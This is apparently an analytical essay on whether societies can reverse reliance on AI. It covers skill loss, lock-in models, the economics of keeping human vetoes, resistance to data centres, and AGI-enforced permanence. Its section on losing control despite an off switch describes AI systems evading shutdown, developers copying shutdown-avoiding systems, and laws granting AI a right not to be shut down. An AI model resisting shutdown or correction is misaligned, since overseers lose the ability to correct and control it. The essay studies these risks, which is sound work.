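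### Lost skill

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied examinations done without AI at four Polish centres that had begun using it to point out possible adenomas. According to *The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026), doctors in the study found an adenoma in 28.4% of these examinations in the three months before the AI arrived and in 22.4% in the three months after.

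That is six fewer patients in every hundred, and the doctors were experienced. But the study covered only 1,443 examinations, and the true fall could plausibly be from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. It wasn't randomised, so something else may have changed at the same time. We also can't tell from it whether the doctors would have recovered after a few months without AI, which matters more for reversal than the size of the loss.

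Airline pilots have relied on automation for much longer. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) cites research in which pilots had kept their manual flying skills but got worse at the thinking that automation had taken over. Around 40% failed basic tests of situational awareness in a simulator. The paper also cites a study by Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hoermann (2016), which concluded that automation erodes pilots' fine motor skills too. The US aviation regulator now recommends that pilots fly by hand more often when they aren't busy.

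Students show a similar pattern. Park and colleagues describe an experiment by Hamsa Bastani and others in which students who practised with GPT-4 later scored 17% lower than a control group in an exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers did not have this effect. The students who scored lower may have failed to learn a skill rather than lost one they already had. Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, points out that researchers have measured the loss of existing skills less often.

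The main contrary evidence concerns calculators. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' skills, including problem-solving. It concludes that nobody yet knows whether generative AI will follow this pattern. The results may differ because the students with calculators were still having maths lessons, whereas a doctor whose AI points out every adenoma may practise searching much less.

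### Lost staff and records

An organisation also loses a skill when the people who have it leave without training successors. Junior staff often become experts by doing the simpler work that AI takes over first.

Newer payroll data suggest that the drop in entry-level jobs that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in 2025 has deepened. Catrinescu reports that by June 2026, employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations, compared with 15% a year earlier. European and international economic bodies are more cautious and attribute most of the recent weakness in youth employment to other causes.

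A firm that stops training juniors may not notice the effect for years. In Catrinescu's model of such a firm, output doesn't fall until 2032, when the firm runs short of senior staff. The loss reaches 1.5% by 2035 and 9% by 2050. The dates depend heavily on the assumptions, but the delay seems realistic because existing senior staff can keep working until they retire.

Taking a task back is also harder when the records and conventions for doing it are out of date. The economic historian Paul David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, compares an organisation's channels and codes for passing on information to durable equipment. In a finance office, these codes might include a spreadsheet that only three people understand, or an agreement about which department's forecasts to discount. If the office delegates the work and stops using these codes, it has little reason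 to keep them up to date, and it may never have written some of them down.

Public records can decline in the same way. Programmers used to post more than 200,000 new questions a month on Stack Overflow, a website where other programmers answered them publicly. By July 2026 they were posting about 1,400. The decline began before chatbots arrived and sped up afterward. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) discusses a model by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues in which AI gives people good private answers, people stop producing public knowledge, and the shared stock shrinks. The paper describes this outcome as possible but avoidable if people keep collecting and checking what they know.

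### Systems, profits and laws built around the AI

A system is harder to change when others are connected to it. New railway lines have nearly always copied the gauge (the distance between the rails) of the lines they join, even when engineers preferred another, according to the encyclopedia article *Path Dependence*. A company that later wants a different gauge has to pay for the conversion and persuade its neighbours to convert. Similarly, if the city's payroll, its housing department and its lenders all take figures directly from the budget system, the council can't replace that system without changes to their systems too.

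Some people will also have good reasons to defend the arrangement. The company that sells the system wants to keep the contract. The council has probably spent the analysts' salaries on something else, perhaps a youth centre that would have to close if the council rehired analysts. These people know what they would lose, while being able to write a budget without AI benefits each resident only slightly and may not matter for years.

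Laws can assume that a system is in use, or that it works. Suppose a state requires cities to publish a revised budget within two days of any change in tax revenue, because AI makes that easy. A city that went back to human analysts would then break the law. English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless someone produces evidence that it wasn't. The Post Office prosecuted hundreds of branch managers using figures from Horizon, its faulty accounting system, and the managers had little access to the evidence they needed to challenge it. Parliament eventually had to pass a law in 2024 to quash convictions.

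### Increasing returns

A choice can become hard to undo even if nobody loses a skill. The economist Brian Arthur showed how in a 1989 paper, "Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events". *Increasing returns* means that an option becomes more attractive as more people choose it. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) lists Arthur's reasons: people get better at using a popular technology, it is more useful when others have it too, and large-scale production is cheaper.

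In Arthur's model, buyers arrive in random order and each chooses one of two technologies. Some naturally prefer one and some the other, but each technology becomes more valuable as more buyers choose it. At first, buyers follow their own tastes, and the lead goes back and forth. If one technology by chance gets far enough ahead, even buyers who would naturally prefer the other choose the leader, and from then on its lead can only grow. Arthur calls this *lock-in*, a term people now use more broadly for passing a point after which some feature of society is very likely to last.

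To illustrate the model with invented numbers, an office values human-run service at 10 and AI-run service at 6, plus 0.5 for each office by which the system it uses leads the other. If AI leads by *L* offices, AI-run service is worth 6 + 0.5*L*. This exceeds 10 when *L* is above 8, so the office then switches to AI.

Suppose half of all offices have the opposite tastes, and offices choose in random order. On average, 81 of them will choose before either system leads by more than 8, and each system is equally likely to reach that lead first. If AI-run service does, and its lead grows to 20, it is worth 16 to our office. Going back alone would give the office 10, a loss of 6. The office would be getting 20 if human-run service had won by the same margin, so it has ended up worse off than it could have been, although it never made a choice that was bad for it at the time.

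### Are harmful cases rare?

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubt that markets often get stuck like this. In *Path Dependence, Lock-in and History* (1995), they accept that small early events can decide which product wins. But the winner may be as good as the alternative, or people may regret a choice that was reasonable given what they knew. Neither case shows a mistake that could have been corrected. That would require people to be stuck with a product they knew was worse, even though the gain from changing exceeded the cost. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that this depends on "highly restrictive and implausible assumptions".

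They reason partly that someone could make money by fixing such a mistake. In the illustration, each office that goes back cuts AI's lead by 2, because AI loses an office and human-run service gains one. The first office would need a payment of 6 to make up for its loss, the next 5, then 4, 3, 2 and 1. A company selling human-run service could therefore bring the lead down to 8 by paying six offices a total of 21. Similar offices would then no longer lose by going back, and if many of them became customers, the company could easily recover its money.

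This argument is strong for products such as video recorders, Liebowitz and Margolis's example, but it applies less well to a city budget. A company can own a video format and profit from its success, but nobody owns the practice of having people write budgets. In a later article (1998), Margolis and Liebowitz say that claims of harmful lock-in lack empirical support in private markets, but add that "less is known" in nonmarket contexts.

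Their definition of a mistake also leaves out much of what matters for control. Suppose a city sensibly adopts an AI system, regrets it ten years later, and finds that the drawbacks of going back would outweigh the benefits. An economist could say that nobody made an avoidable error, but the city would still have no worthwhile way to change direction. People could therefore lose control through a series of reasonable choices even if harmful lock-in in the strict sense were very rare.

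### How delay closes the way back

In a second example, also with invented numbers, the cost of reversal keeps rising. Suppose stopping an arrangement would save 10 units of harm and costs 4 today, and the cost grows by 10% a year. After *t* years it is 4 × 1.1^*t*, which reaches 10 after about nine and a half years. From then on, stopping costs more than it saves, so a council that looks only at costs and benefits will leave the arrangement in place, although the harm is just as great as before.

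In practice, the city may lose the ability to take the task back even earlier. If it can't spend more than 6, it has just over four years to stop delegating. For several years after that, stopping would still be worthwhile, but the city couldn't afford it.

The result depends on the cost growing faster than the harm. If both grow by 10% a year, stopping is as worthwhile in year 20 as it is today, provided the city can still afford it. The cost could also fall, for instance if better AI made it easier to train new analysts or convert old records. So delay is most dangerous when the harm stays steady while the skills and staff needed to go back disappear.

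### What the 2026 models assume

In several models published in 2026, people can get stuck relying on AI. The models differ in how they produce this result, and some of them assume much of it.

In Lambiotte's model, people copy others who seem to be doing well. Skill runs from 0 to 1, an expert's work is worth 1, and AI-assisted work has a fixed value whatever the user's skill. Experts switch to AI only if AI-assisted work is worth more than 1. But once everyone has lost their skill, anyone who stops using AI starts near 0 and may give up before getting good. With the model's usual settings, people go back to working without AI only if AI-assisted work is worth less than about 0.32. Between 0.32 and 1, people keep working the way they already do, whether as experts or with AI.

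A temporary advantage can therefore have a lasting effect. Lambiotte raised the value of AI-assisted work from 0.6 to 1.2, as a period of low prices might, and then lowered it again. Every simulated population recovered when the boost lasted 15 units of time, but none did when it lasted 17. If people reconsider their use of AI about once a week, the threshold is roughly four months. But the people in the model copy others without thinking ahead, and Lambiotte did not fit the model to data.

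Park and colleagues find something closer to a permanent loss, largely because they assume that people relearn faster when they have kept some skill. In their model, people who stop delegating improve at a rate proportional to (*H* + 0.01)(1 − *H*), where *H* is their remaining skill. Someone with half her skill left therefore relearns about 25 times as fast as someone with none. Lambiotte instead assumes that people learn fastest when they know least. That probably fits a single beginner with good teachers better, but a society that has also lost its teachers may be closer to what Park and colleagues describe.

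They write that a society might need centuries to recover from a decade of delegation. They also predict that skill collapses once AI reaches about 85% of human ability, but they call this threshold a hypothesis because the evidence they use is about how fast skills fade, not whether the threshold exists.

*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) shows that a person can lose some skill by delegating work to AI without becoming trapped in reliance on it. If she always delegates the same share *p* of her work, her skill settles at the same level wherever she starts. With the paper's default settings, that level is (1 − *p*)/(1 + *p*), so someone who delegates a fifth of her work keeps two-thirds of full skill. She can become trapped only if she delegates more whenever AI does better than she does. She then ends up either highly skilled or heavily reliant, depending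 on where she started, and better AI makes heavy reliance more likely. The model is meant as a qualitative picture, but it suggests that a fixed rule about how much work to keep could help.

*The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) models local firms whose employees spend their wages in the area, while the fees for AI go elsewhere. If every firm automates, local customers have less to spend, and no single firm can afford to rebuild its team, even though every firm would earn more if they all kept their teams. Recovery is still worthwhile if enough teams survive, because each rebuilt team brings customers to other firms. If too few are left, the benefits no longer cover the cost of recruiting and training. Firms that automated could pay those with teams until the teams recovered, and the payments could then stop. The model assumes that displaced workers don't quickly find other local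 jobs that pay as well.

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) predicts that governments will lose the capacity to challenge AI decisions within 15 to 20 years. In the main equation, capacity shrinks by up to 8% a year through delegation and another 9% through disuse. Capacity never grows in the equation, because Sahoo assumes that rebuilding it would always lose out to other uses of the money. The model therefore shows how fast capacity might disappear without rebuilding, but gives little reason to think that nobody would rebuild it.

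A change can also be called "irreversible" just because nobody has a reason to reverse it. In *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026) prove that once giving a task entirely to AI is a firm's cheapest option, it remains the cheapest. They assume that human costs stay fixed, AI costs never rise, and switching between the two is almost free. The firm could therefore easily return to human staff, but would have no financial reason to. The result would no longer apply if the AI supplier later raised its price.

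### Reversals that worked

The US Naval Academy dropped its course on navigating by the sun and stars in the late 1990s because satellite navigation was so much more accurate. It brought the subject back in 2015, partly because an enemy might jam or hack the satellite signals. The Navy didn't have to rediscover the method, because merchant marine officers had never stopped learning it, the US Naval Observatory still published the tables of star positions, and some older naval officers remembered their training. The Navy also kept using satellites, so it added a fallback without losing the benefits of satellite navigation.

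In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The crew had become confused about which touchscreen consoles controlled the steering and engines. The Navy then asked sailors about their controls, and they strongly preferred physical throttles. In 2019 it said it would put physical throttles back on its destroyers. The sailors already knew how to use them, and the Navy could replace one piece of equipment without redesigning the ship.

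Australia's reversal was much harder. From 2015 its government used an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to look for people it had overpaid in welfare. The scheme divided a person's yearly income from tax records evenly across 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then claimed benefits for the other six would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including when she had no job. The government could then demand money she didn't owe. The scheme used simple arithmetic rather than AI, but it replaced checks that staff had made.

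In November 2019, the government conceded in court that it had no lawful basis for a debt it had calculated this way, and it stopped relying on the method. The following year it promised to refund about A$720 million. The government could reverse course partly because Parliament had never changed the law to allow such averaging, so legal aid lawyers could bring a case under the old rules. The government also still had records of who had paid, and staff who could check a person's payslips.

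Even so, it took more than four years. Government lawyers had warned as early as 2014 that the method might be unlawful, but ministers were counting on the savings. Refunds couldn't undo all the harm. Some families told a later royal commission that the debts had contributed to a relative's suicide.

In all three cases, the knowledge or equipment for the older method still existed somewhere, and someone had the authority to order its return. None of the organisations had to replace anything as complicated as an AI system that writes a whole budget. All three reversals also succeeded, so we can't infer from them how often such attempts fail.

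### What a fallback would cost

A fallback is a way of doing the task if the AI fails or people decide to stop using it. For the city, it could be a simpler budget model and two analysts who know how to use it. It doesn't have to restore the old finance office, and it could include a different AI system from another supplier. But the analysts need practice, which they could get by preparing one department's budget each year without AI and comparing the results.

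Park and colleagues use a simulation to estimate how much practice might help. With AI at 90% of human ability, people who do a fifth of their tasks without it end up with 92% more skill than people who follow no such rule, but this raises their skill only from 0.16 to 0.31 on a scale where 1 is full ability. People who do two-fifths of their tasks unaided still keep only about half of their full ability. So a token day of practice may not prepare people to run a service in an emergency.

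The more AI speeds up work, the more output an organisation loses when its staff practise without it. Park and colleagues assume that people get about 20% less done on a day without AI, so one such day in five reduces the week's output by about 4%. But if AI lets people do ten times as much, a day without it loses 90% of that day's output, or 18% of the week's. An organisation may therefore be tempted to drop the practice just when its staff rely on AI most.

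It can be cheaper to protect the supply of future experts. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes that systems for assigning work should track what junior staff can do and give them tasks slightly beyond it, even if AI could do them faster. Lambiotte's model also supports spending on training. In the model, people take a task back at 0.49 instead of 0.32 if they relearn twice as fast, but slowing the loss of skill doesn't change that point.

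Whether a fallback is worth its cost depends on how likely people are to need it. As *Metis AI* (2026) describes, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that when a decision is irreversible and its results are uncertain, being able to choose differently later has a value of its own. In the earlier illustration, suppose there is an even chance that the arrangement will do 10 units of harm, and nobody will know for ten years. By then, going back would cost more than 10, so a city without a fallback would put up with the harm, and its expected loss is 5. A fallback that costs 1 and keeps the cost of going back at 4 would reduce the expected loss to 3. If the chance of harm were only one in ten, the city would do slightly better without the fallback.

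A city can probably afford two analysts it may never need, since few residents will move away over such a small cost. A company may find this harder if its competitors keep no backup analysts and charge less.

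## Whether people can act together to stop or reverse the process

A company could more easily keep human analysts as a backup if its rivals did too. Reversing the change therefore depends partly on getting rivals to act together. This would be true even if engineers made AI perfectly easy to turn off.

*The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (GideonF, 2025) considers how people could permanently lose control even if they can turn every AI system off. It assumes that developers know how to build AI that shuts down when its principal asks, never tries to prevent shutdown, and does roughly what its principal wants. GideonF's mentors included Kulveit and Duvenaud.

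### Eight ways to lose control despite an off switch

Two of GideonF's eight pathways start with the people who hold the switches. A few of them may end up with all the power, for instance as the board of a fully automated company, leaving everyone else without a switch. Or the holders may give up their switches, perhaps because they come to think that shutting down an AI is like killing it, or because they fear that a hacker or another board member will press the switch at the wrong moment.

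Later AI systems may be harder to shut down than early ones. The method that kept early systems easy to shut down may fail on more capable ones, or developers may keep copying whichever systems happen to avoid shutdown. Legislators may also give AI systems a right not to be shut down arbitrarily, perhaps in a part of the constitution that nobody can amend. If AI produces most of a society's culture, both people and AI systems may learn from that culture to favour leaving AI in charge.

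The last three obstacles come from the society around the AI. Shutting it down may do too much harm once food, money and electricity depend on it. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, people can be technically able to stop a system and still be under strong pressure to keep it running. Competition may ruin any organisation that uses its off switch. People may also never coordinate well enough to use their switches together.

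These are sketches that GideonF published to get feedback, and several could happen at once. Some don't answer the puzzle, because people who give up their switches, or build AI that ignores them, no longer have the off switch that the puzzle assumed. The cases are harder when every switch still works but people would lose too much by using it. Coordination matters most there, because people who agreed to act together could share the losses from a shutdown and wouldn't have to fear that a rival would take advantage of it. GideonF therefore doesn't count people in a world of automated companies as permanently disempowered while they might still learn to coordinate.

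### What it costs to keep a veto

The competitive pathway doesn't require bad intentions. Suppose AI runs two rival companies, each with a board that can veto the AI's decisions. The invented numbers below show how well each company's owners do in a year, counting both profit and the value they place on being able to change course.

| | B keeps its veto | B drops its veto |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its veto** | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 1, B gets 8 |
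| **A drops its veto** | A gets 8, B gets 1 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

The two companies face a prisoner's dilemma, as the two insurers that automated did. Each does better by dropping its veto whatever the other does, so both drop it and end up with 3 when they could have had 6. Unlike the insurers, these owners also give up their means of reversing the decision.

Each owner may also plan to let the others use their vetoes first, win the market while those competitors are slowed down, and use their own veto afterwards. If every owner waits for the others, nobody uses a veto.

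The companies may both keep their vetoes if they compete year after year and each can see what the other has done. Suppose B's board will drop its veto as soon as it notices that A's has gone. If A drops its veto, it gains 2 in each year before B notices and loses 3 in each year after that, so A does better to keep its veto if B notices quickly and the rivalry lasts. With AI, B might not notice quickly, because outsiders can't easily tell whether a board examines its AI's proposals or just approves them. The rivalry might not last either, because a company that got far enough ahead might never have to deal with the same rival again.

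Companies without a working human veto could also take over a market just by growing faster, even if no company ever changed its policy. Suppose companies with a veto hold 90% of a market and grow 5% a year, while companies without one hold 10% and grow 10% a year. The first group starts nine times as large, but the second gains on it by a factor of 1.10/1.05 each year, so the two are the same size after ln 9 / ln(1.10/1.05), or about 47 years. After another 47 years, the companies with a veto hold only 10%.

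A wider gap in growth shortens this a lot:

| Yearly growth without a veto | Years until the shares are equal, if companies with a veto start at 90% | The same, if they start at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 232 | 485 |
| 10% | 47 | 99 |
| 20% | 16 | 34 |
| 50% | 6 | 13 |

Starting with 99% of the market instead of 90% roughly doubles the time, which helps a lot if the gap is small but not much if it is large. With a gap of 6%, governments could probably deal with the problem whenever they liked, but with a gap of 50%, they might have less time than it takes to pass and enforce a major law.

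Nobody has measured the real gap, and it could be close to zero. If owners keep only a rarely used right to vote for a change, as in Greenblatt's version, their company might grow as fast as one with no owners. A veto slows growth if the AI has to wait for people to approve everyday decisions, or if the company has to employ people who understand those decisions well enough to object. But a veto without such people may be like the city council's yearly vote. The growth model therefore applies to vetoes that people could actually use, which are also the ones most likely to slow growth.

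The model also keeps both growth rates fixed for decades and leaves out everything people might do in response. In practice, fast-growing companies could run short of land or electricity, customers could boycott them, and a government could require every company to keep a veto.

### A future without a fight

Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that the main mistake in gradual scenarios is leaving out how people would push back. He criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar account by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which smaller harms from AI build up until society collapses. He argues that every feedback loop in these scenarios makes the danger worse and none slows it down, as one would if job losses led to strikes and the strikes led to limits on automation. People appear mostly as onlookers, which he finds hard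 to reconcile with the history of technology.

Jedlička describes several social mechanisms that could redirect the process. One is that people act on what they believe is happening, whether or not they are right. If enough customers believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, workers who blame AI for layoffs may organise against it even if the real cause was bad management.

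Beliefs like these can lead to organised conflict. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and incomes depend on AI, facing a bloc of people who have lost work or independence to it. He points out that the workers AI threatens are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the workers machines replaced in the past.

He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union's labour protections may soften the shock, and China's government can control both how companies use AI and what people say about it. Psychology could weaken or strengthen resistance, since some people will grow attached to AI companions, while others will feel that AI restricts their freedom and try to win it back.

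So he predicts many possible paths, some with sudden reversals, whereas gradual scenarios have one. He calls one kind of reversal a "social singularity", in which people react so strongly to the AI they expect that they change how companies develop it, perhaps before the most advanced AI exists. People who believe a forecast that AI will take over could therefore prevent the takeover.

The criticism is fair, and it goes further than the earlier objection that voters might use their share of AI's profits to win a larger share. But it is much more useful for showing that the future is uncertain than for predicting it. If attachment to AI and resentment of it are both likely, almost any outcome would fit, and Jedlička says he is not offering a complete predictive model. He also doesn't claim that resistance would succeed. He writes that a government that suppresses a revolt may strengthen the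 existing order for decades or even permanently. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-run security forces to make suppression easier, so the two accounts may differ mainly about whether people resist early enough.

Jedlička mentions two English revolts against machines, which turned out differently. The Luddites attacked textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, but the industry kept mechanising. In 1830 farm labourers in southern England smashed hundreds of threshing machines, which had taken away their winter work. The government transported hundreds of the rioters to Australia, but the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded in *Captain Swing* (1969) that the threshing machines did not return on the old scale. One likely reason is that labour was cheap, so many farmers gained little from the machines, whereas a mill owner without modern equipment would lose customers to competitors who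 had it. If so, resistance works best where giving up the technology costs least, which is consistent with the growth model.

### Resistance in 2026

American opposition to data centres is the best evidence so far for Jedlička's view. On 3 November, voters sided with limits on them in 40 of 41 local contests (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). They approved five complete bans and twelve partial ones, though nine of the 41 measures were not binding. Nearly 500 communities had already paused or banned data centres by October (ABC 10 News San Diego, 2026, *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers*). Within a week of the election, Edmond, Oklahoma, voted five to nil to extend its pause, one of several examples in Greenwood's (2026) *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*.

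State politics moved the same way. In *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, Bernard (2026) found that the share of state and federal data centre bills offering new or larger incentives to build fell from about 32% in 2025 to 11% in 2026. Aton (2026) reported in *Coming to a county near you* that in August most governors and state lawmakers were still hesitant to follow New York's statewide pause. But in November, voters in Georgia and Maine elected governors who wanted such a pause.

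In *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, Ruddock (2026) reports that campaign groups linked to AI companies and their investors spent millions on the elections but achieved little. This is some evidence against the loop in which companies turn their profits into political power faster than the public can respond. The evidence is limited because residents can see a data centre from the road and may worry that it will raise their electricity bills, whereas they would find it much harder to notice that a council no longer understands its own budget.

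The two largest school districts in the United States have limited how students use AI. Education Week reported in September that New York City had banned student use of generative AI in elementary and middle schools, and that Los Angeles had announced a moratorium for all students. Both districts decided to stop delegating some work to AI, at least for a while. They face less competitive pressure than companies do, because a school doesn't lose pupils to a rival as quickly as a company loses customers.

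The public would also like AI to develop more slowly. In an AP-NORC poll published in October, 64% of American adults said it was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. But a 2026 Ipsos survey of 32 countries found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America more nervous. That fits Jedlička's expectation that countries will diverge, and suggests that an agreement to slow down would need support from governments whose citizens don't particularly want one.

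### Who decides, or where companies build

These votes have had little effect on how much computing power companies can build. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reports an audit by SemiAnalysis, a research firm. Companies were planning data centres that would use about 21 gigawatts of power in areas with a pause, but the firm thought only about 2.3 gigawatts of that was likely to be delayed. That equals about 6% of the 38 gigawatts due to come online in 2027. In most cases, the pause did not cover the site, began after the permit was issued, or would end before construction was due to start.

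Geography explains some of this. Metropolitan areas have passed most of the bans, while about two-thirds of new facilities are going to rural areas, according to *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas* (Tilton, 2026). The 500 communities are also a small share of the roughly 39,000 counties, cities, towns and townships in the United States, so a company that meets opposition in one can usually try another.

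The audit probably understates what resistance could achieve, because it came out before the November votes and left out a pause in Texas. A statewide pause is also much harder for companies to avoid than a city's. Ohio already has more than 200 data centres, but 71% of Ohioans in a university poll favoured a temporary ban on new ones, as Trapnell (2026) notes in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. Data Center Watch (2026), in *Briefing 09/24/2026*, describes governments adopting restrictions before any company has proposed a project, which should make it harder for companies to get permits before restrictions apply.

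A few votes did change who decides. Grove City in Ohio now requires voters' approval for any development that covers more than 50 acres or uses more than 20 megawatts of electricity. Janesville in Wisconsin requires it for a proposed data centre that would cost more than $450 million. In Georgia, Democrats gained control of the commission that regulates electricity companies, for the first time since 1996, after a campaign in which data centres' effect on bills was a major issue.

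These are real gains in control, but only over land and electricity. They don't give people a say in what AI does once companies have built it somewhere. A city that bans data centres can still let an AI system running in another state write its budget. The New York and Los Angeles school bans come closer to the control at issue here, because they limit what people hand over to AI.

Towns also have this power because AI companies need land, water and electricity from them, much as earlier employers needed workers. Local voters can still refuse to provide them. That could give people a lot of influence even after their work is no longer needed, but only if enough of them refuse at once.

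The polls also allow a rough test of whether society changes course when people want it to. Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly, and METR's evidence suggests that it has sped up. This doesn't prove that people have lost control, because telling a pollster that AI is moving too fast requires no sacrifice, and many of the same people use AI and pay for it. The result might be different if they cared enough to vote on it nationally. So far, there is more evidence that the public can get a data centre moved than that it can slow AI development.

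### Competition in 2026

In 2023 Anthropic published a policy implying it would pause if it couldn't make its models safe enough. In February 2026 it replaced this with the third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which no longer includes that promise. Anthropic blamed a collective action problem, arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

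This is close to the reasoning in the table of payoffs, and it comes from a company that had tried harder than most to resist that reasoning. Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation it described had not yet arisen. It gave up the promise because it thought rivals would probably not hold back, so Jedlička's point about beliefs applies to competition as well as resistance. If each company expects the others to race, all of them will, even if each would prefer to slow down.

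The old promise may not have been worth much, however. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that a footnote in the earlier policy already let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor didn't match them. They thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever have paused. Their first reaction to the change was rather negative, but they came to think it was better than leaving in place a promise the company wouldn't follow. They still worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

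According to Anthropic's announcement (2026), another reason for the change, besides competition, was that tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed one of the policy's danger thresholds. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but a slower laboratory study gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies end. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because that would trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. An agreement between several companies could have the same two problems.

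Competition has not removed all restraint either. Anthropic's later delay of at least six weeks suggests that a company can still wait a little while, but it is unclear whether one could wait a year.

Investors and managers are mostly betting that nobody will slow down much. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend a total of up to about $740 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, based on figures Fortune reported in October. By Bloomberg's count, those four companies and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, including leases of up to 30 years. Companies with such long leases have a strong reason to oppose any agreement that would leave their data centres half empty.

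### Agreements that have restrained rivals

Within one country, the simplest solution to a prisoner's dilemma is a law that binds everyone. British textile mills once worked women and teenagers for twelve hours a day or more, and an owner who was the only one to shorten the day risked losing business to the others. In 1847 John Fielden, a mill owner and member of Parliament, persuaded Parliament to pass a law that limited the hours of women and teenagers to ten a day in every mill. A government could likewise require AI companies to keep a working human veto, but companies in other countries could still drop theirs.

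Countries have no government above them, so they need other ways to make agreements hold. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, is one of the most successful examples. Members restricted trade in the chemicals with non-members, so countries gained little by not joining, and richer members paid poorer ones to help them switch. Every country in the United Nations eventually joined. The agreement also survived serious cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical had been rising for several years, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions soon fell again.

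Nearly every country has also joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, but it failed to restrain the Soviet Union, one of the rivals for which it mattered most. The convention banned developing and producing biological weapons but set up no inspections. The Soviet Union helped write it, then secretly expanded its own programme until tens of thousands of people worked in it. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the Soviet authorities blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Russia admitted the programme's existence only in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

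Two differences seem to explain most of this. Anyone with the right instruments could detect the banned chemicals in the air, but a weapons laboratory looks much like a vaccine laboratory from outside. Companies could also make refrigerators and spray cans with other chemicals at a fairly modest cost, so countries gave up little by complying. By contrast, a Soviet general who believed, as many did, that the Americans were cheating too would have thought that complying with the weapons ban could lose a war.

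Governments could probably check a limit on the largest data centres, because one that uses a gigawatt of electricity is hard to hide. It would be much harder to check that a company's staff could still overrule its AI. Inspectors could ask the company to overrule the AI on a real decision and see whether its staff could carry this out, but the company might train a few people to pass the inspection and leave everything else to the AI. Governments may therefore find it easier to agree on limits to companies' computing power than on how much of the companies' decision-making people should keep, although gradual disempowerment depends more on the second.

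Unlike the chemicals, more capable AI also has no substitute. A country that held back would give up medical and military advantages, and it would have to trust that others were giving them up too. But only a few companies can currently build the most advanced systems, and a few rivals are easier to watch than many.

Companies could start by making promises that depend on each other. Anthropic's new policy includes some that apply only if it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. If several companies made matching promises, all could take effect together, so none would have to go first. Each company would still need to know what the others were doing, and Williams and Freund note that Anthropic's new safety reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

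## Whether AI could make an arrangement permanent

People who failed to act together in time have usually had another chance later, because no political order has lasted forever. The East India Company annexed Awadh in 1856, and two years later the British government took India from the Company. The Nazi regime, which Hitler said would last a thousand years, ended after twelve. If an order run by AI would also end eventually, people who had lost control might regain it, though perhaps only after a very long wait.

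In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it possible to build an institution that pursued almost any chosen goal for millions of years. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. They say much less about whether anyone would want to build such an institution.

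### What counts as lock-in

They define a feature of society as locked in at a particular time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. Suppose a very well-informed observer in 2040 gives each of ten constitutions a 10% chance of governing the world in the year 3000. If AI then begins to enforce one of them and the observer's estimate for that one rises to 95%, a lock-in event has occurred, even though the constitution might still fail.

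It is difficult to define lock-in as a state that people can't leave, though this may seem more natural, because the definition depends on who counts as able to change that state. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) takes a similar approach when it describes key aspects of a civilisation's future as almost impossible to change. Suppose AI guardians could rewrite the constitution at any time, but their makers built them never to want to. It is unclear whether this constitution is "impossible to change", but an observer can still say that it will almost certainly last.

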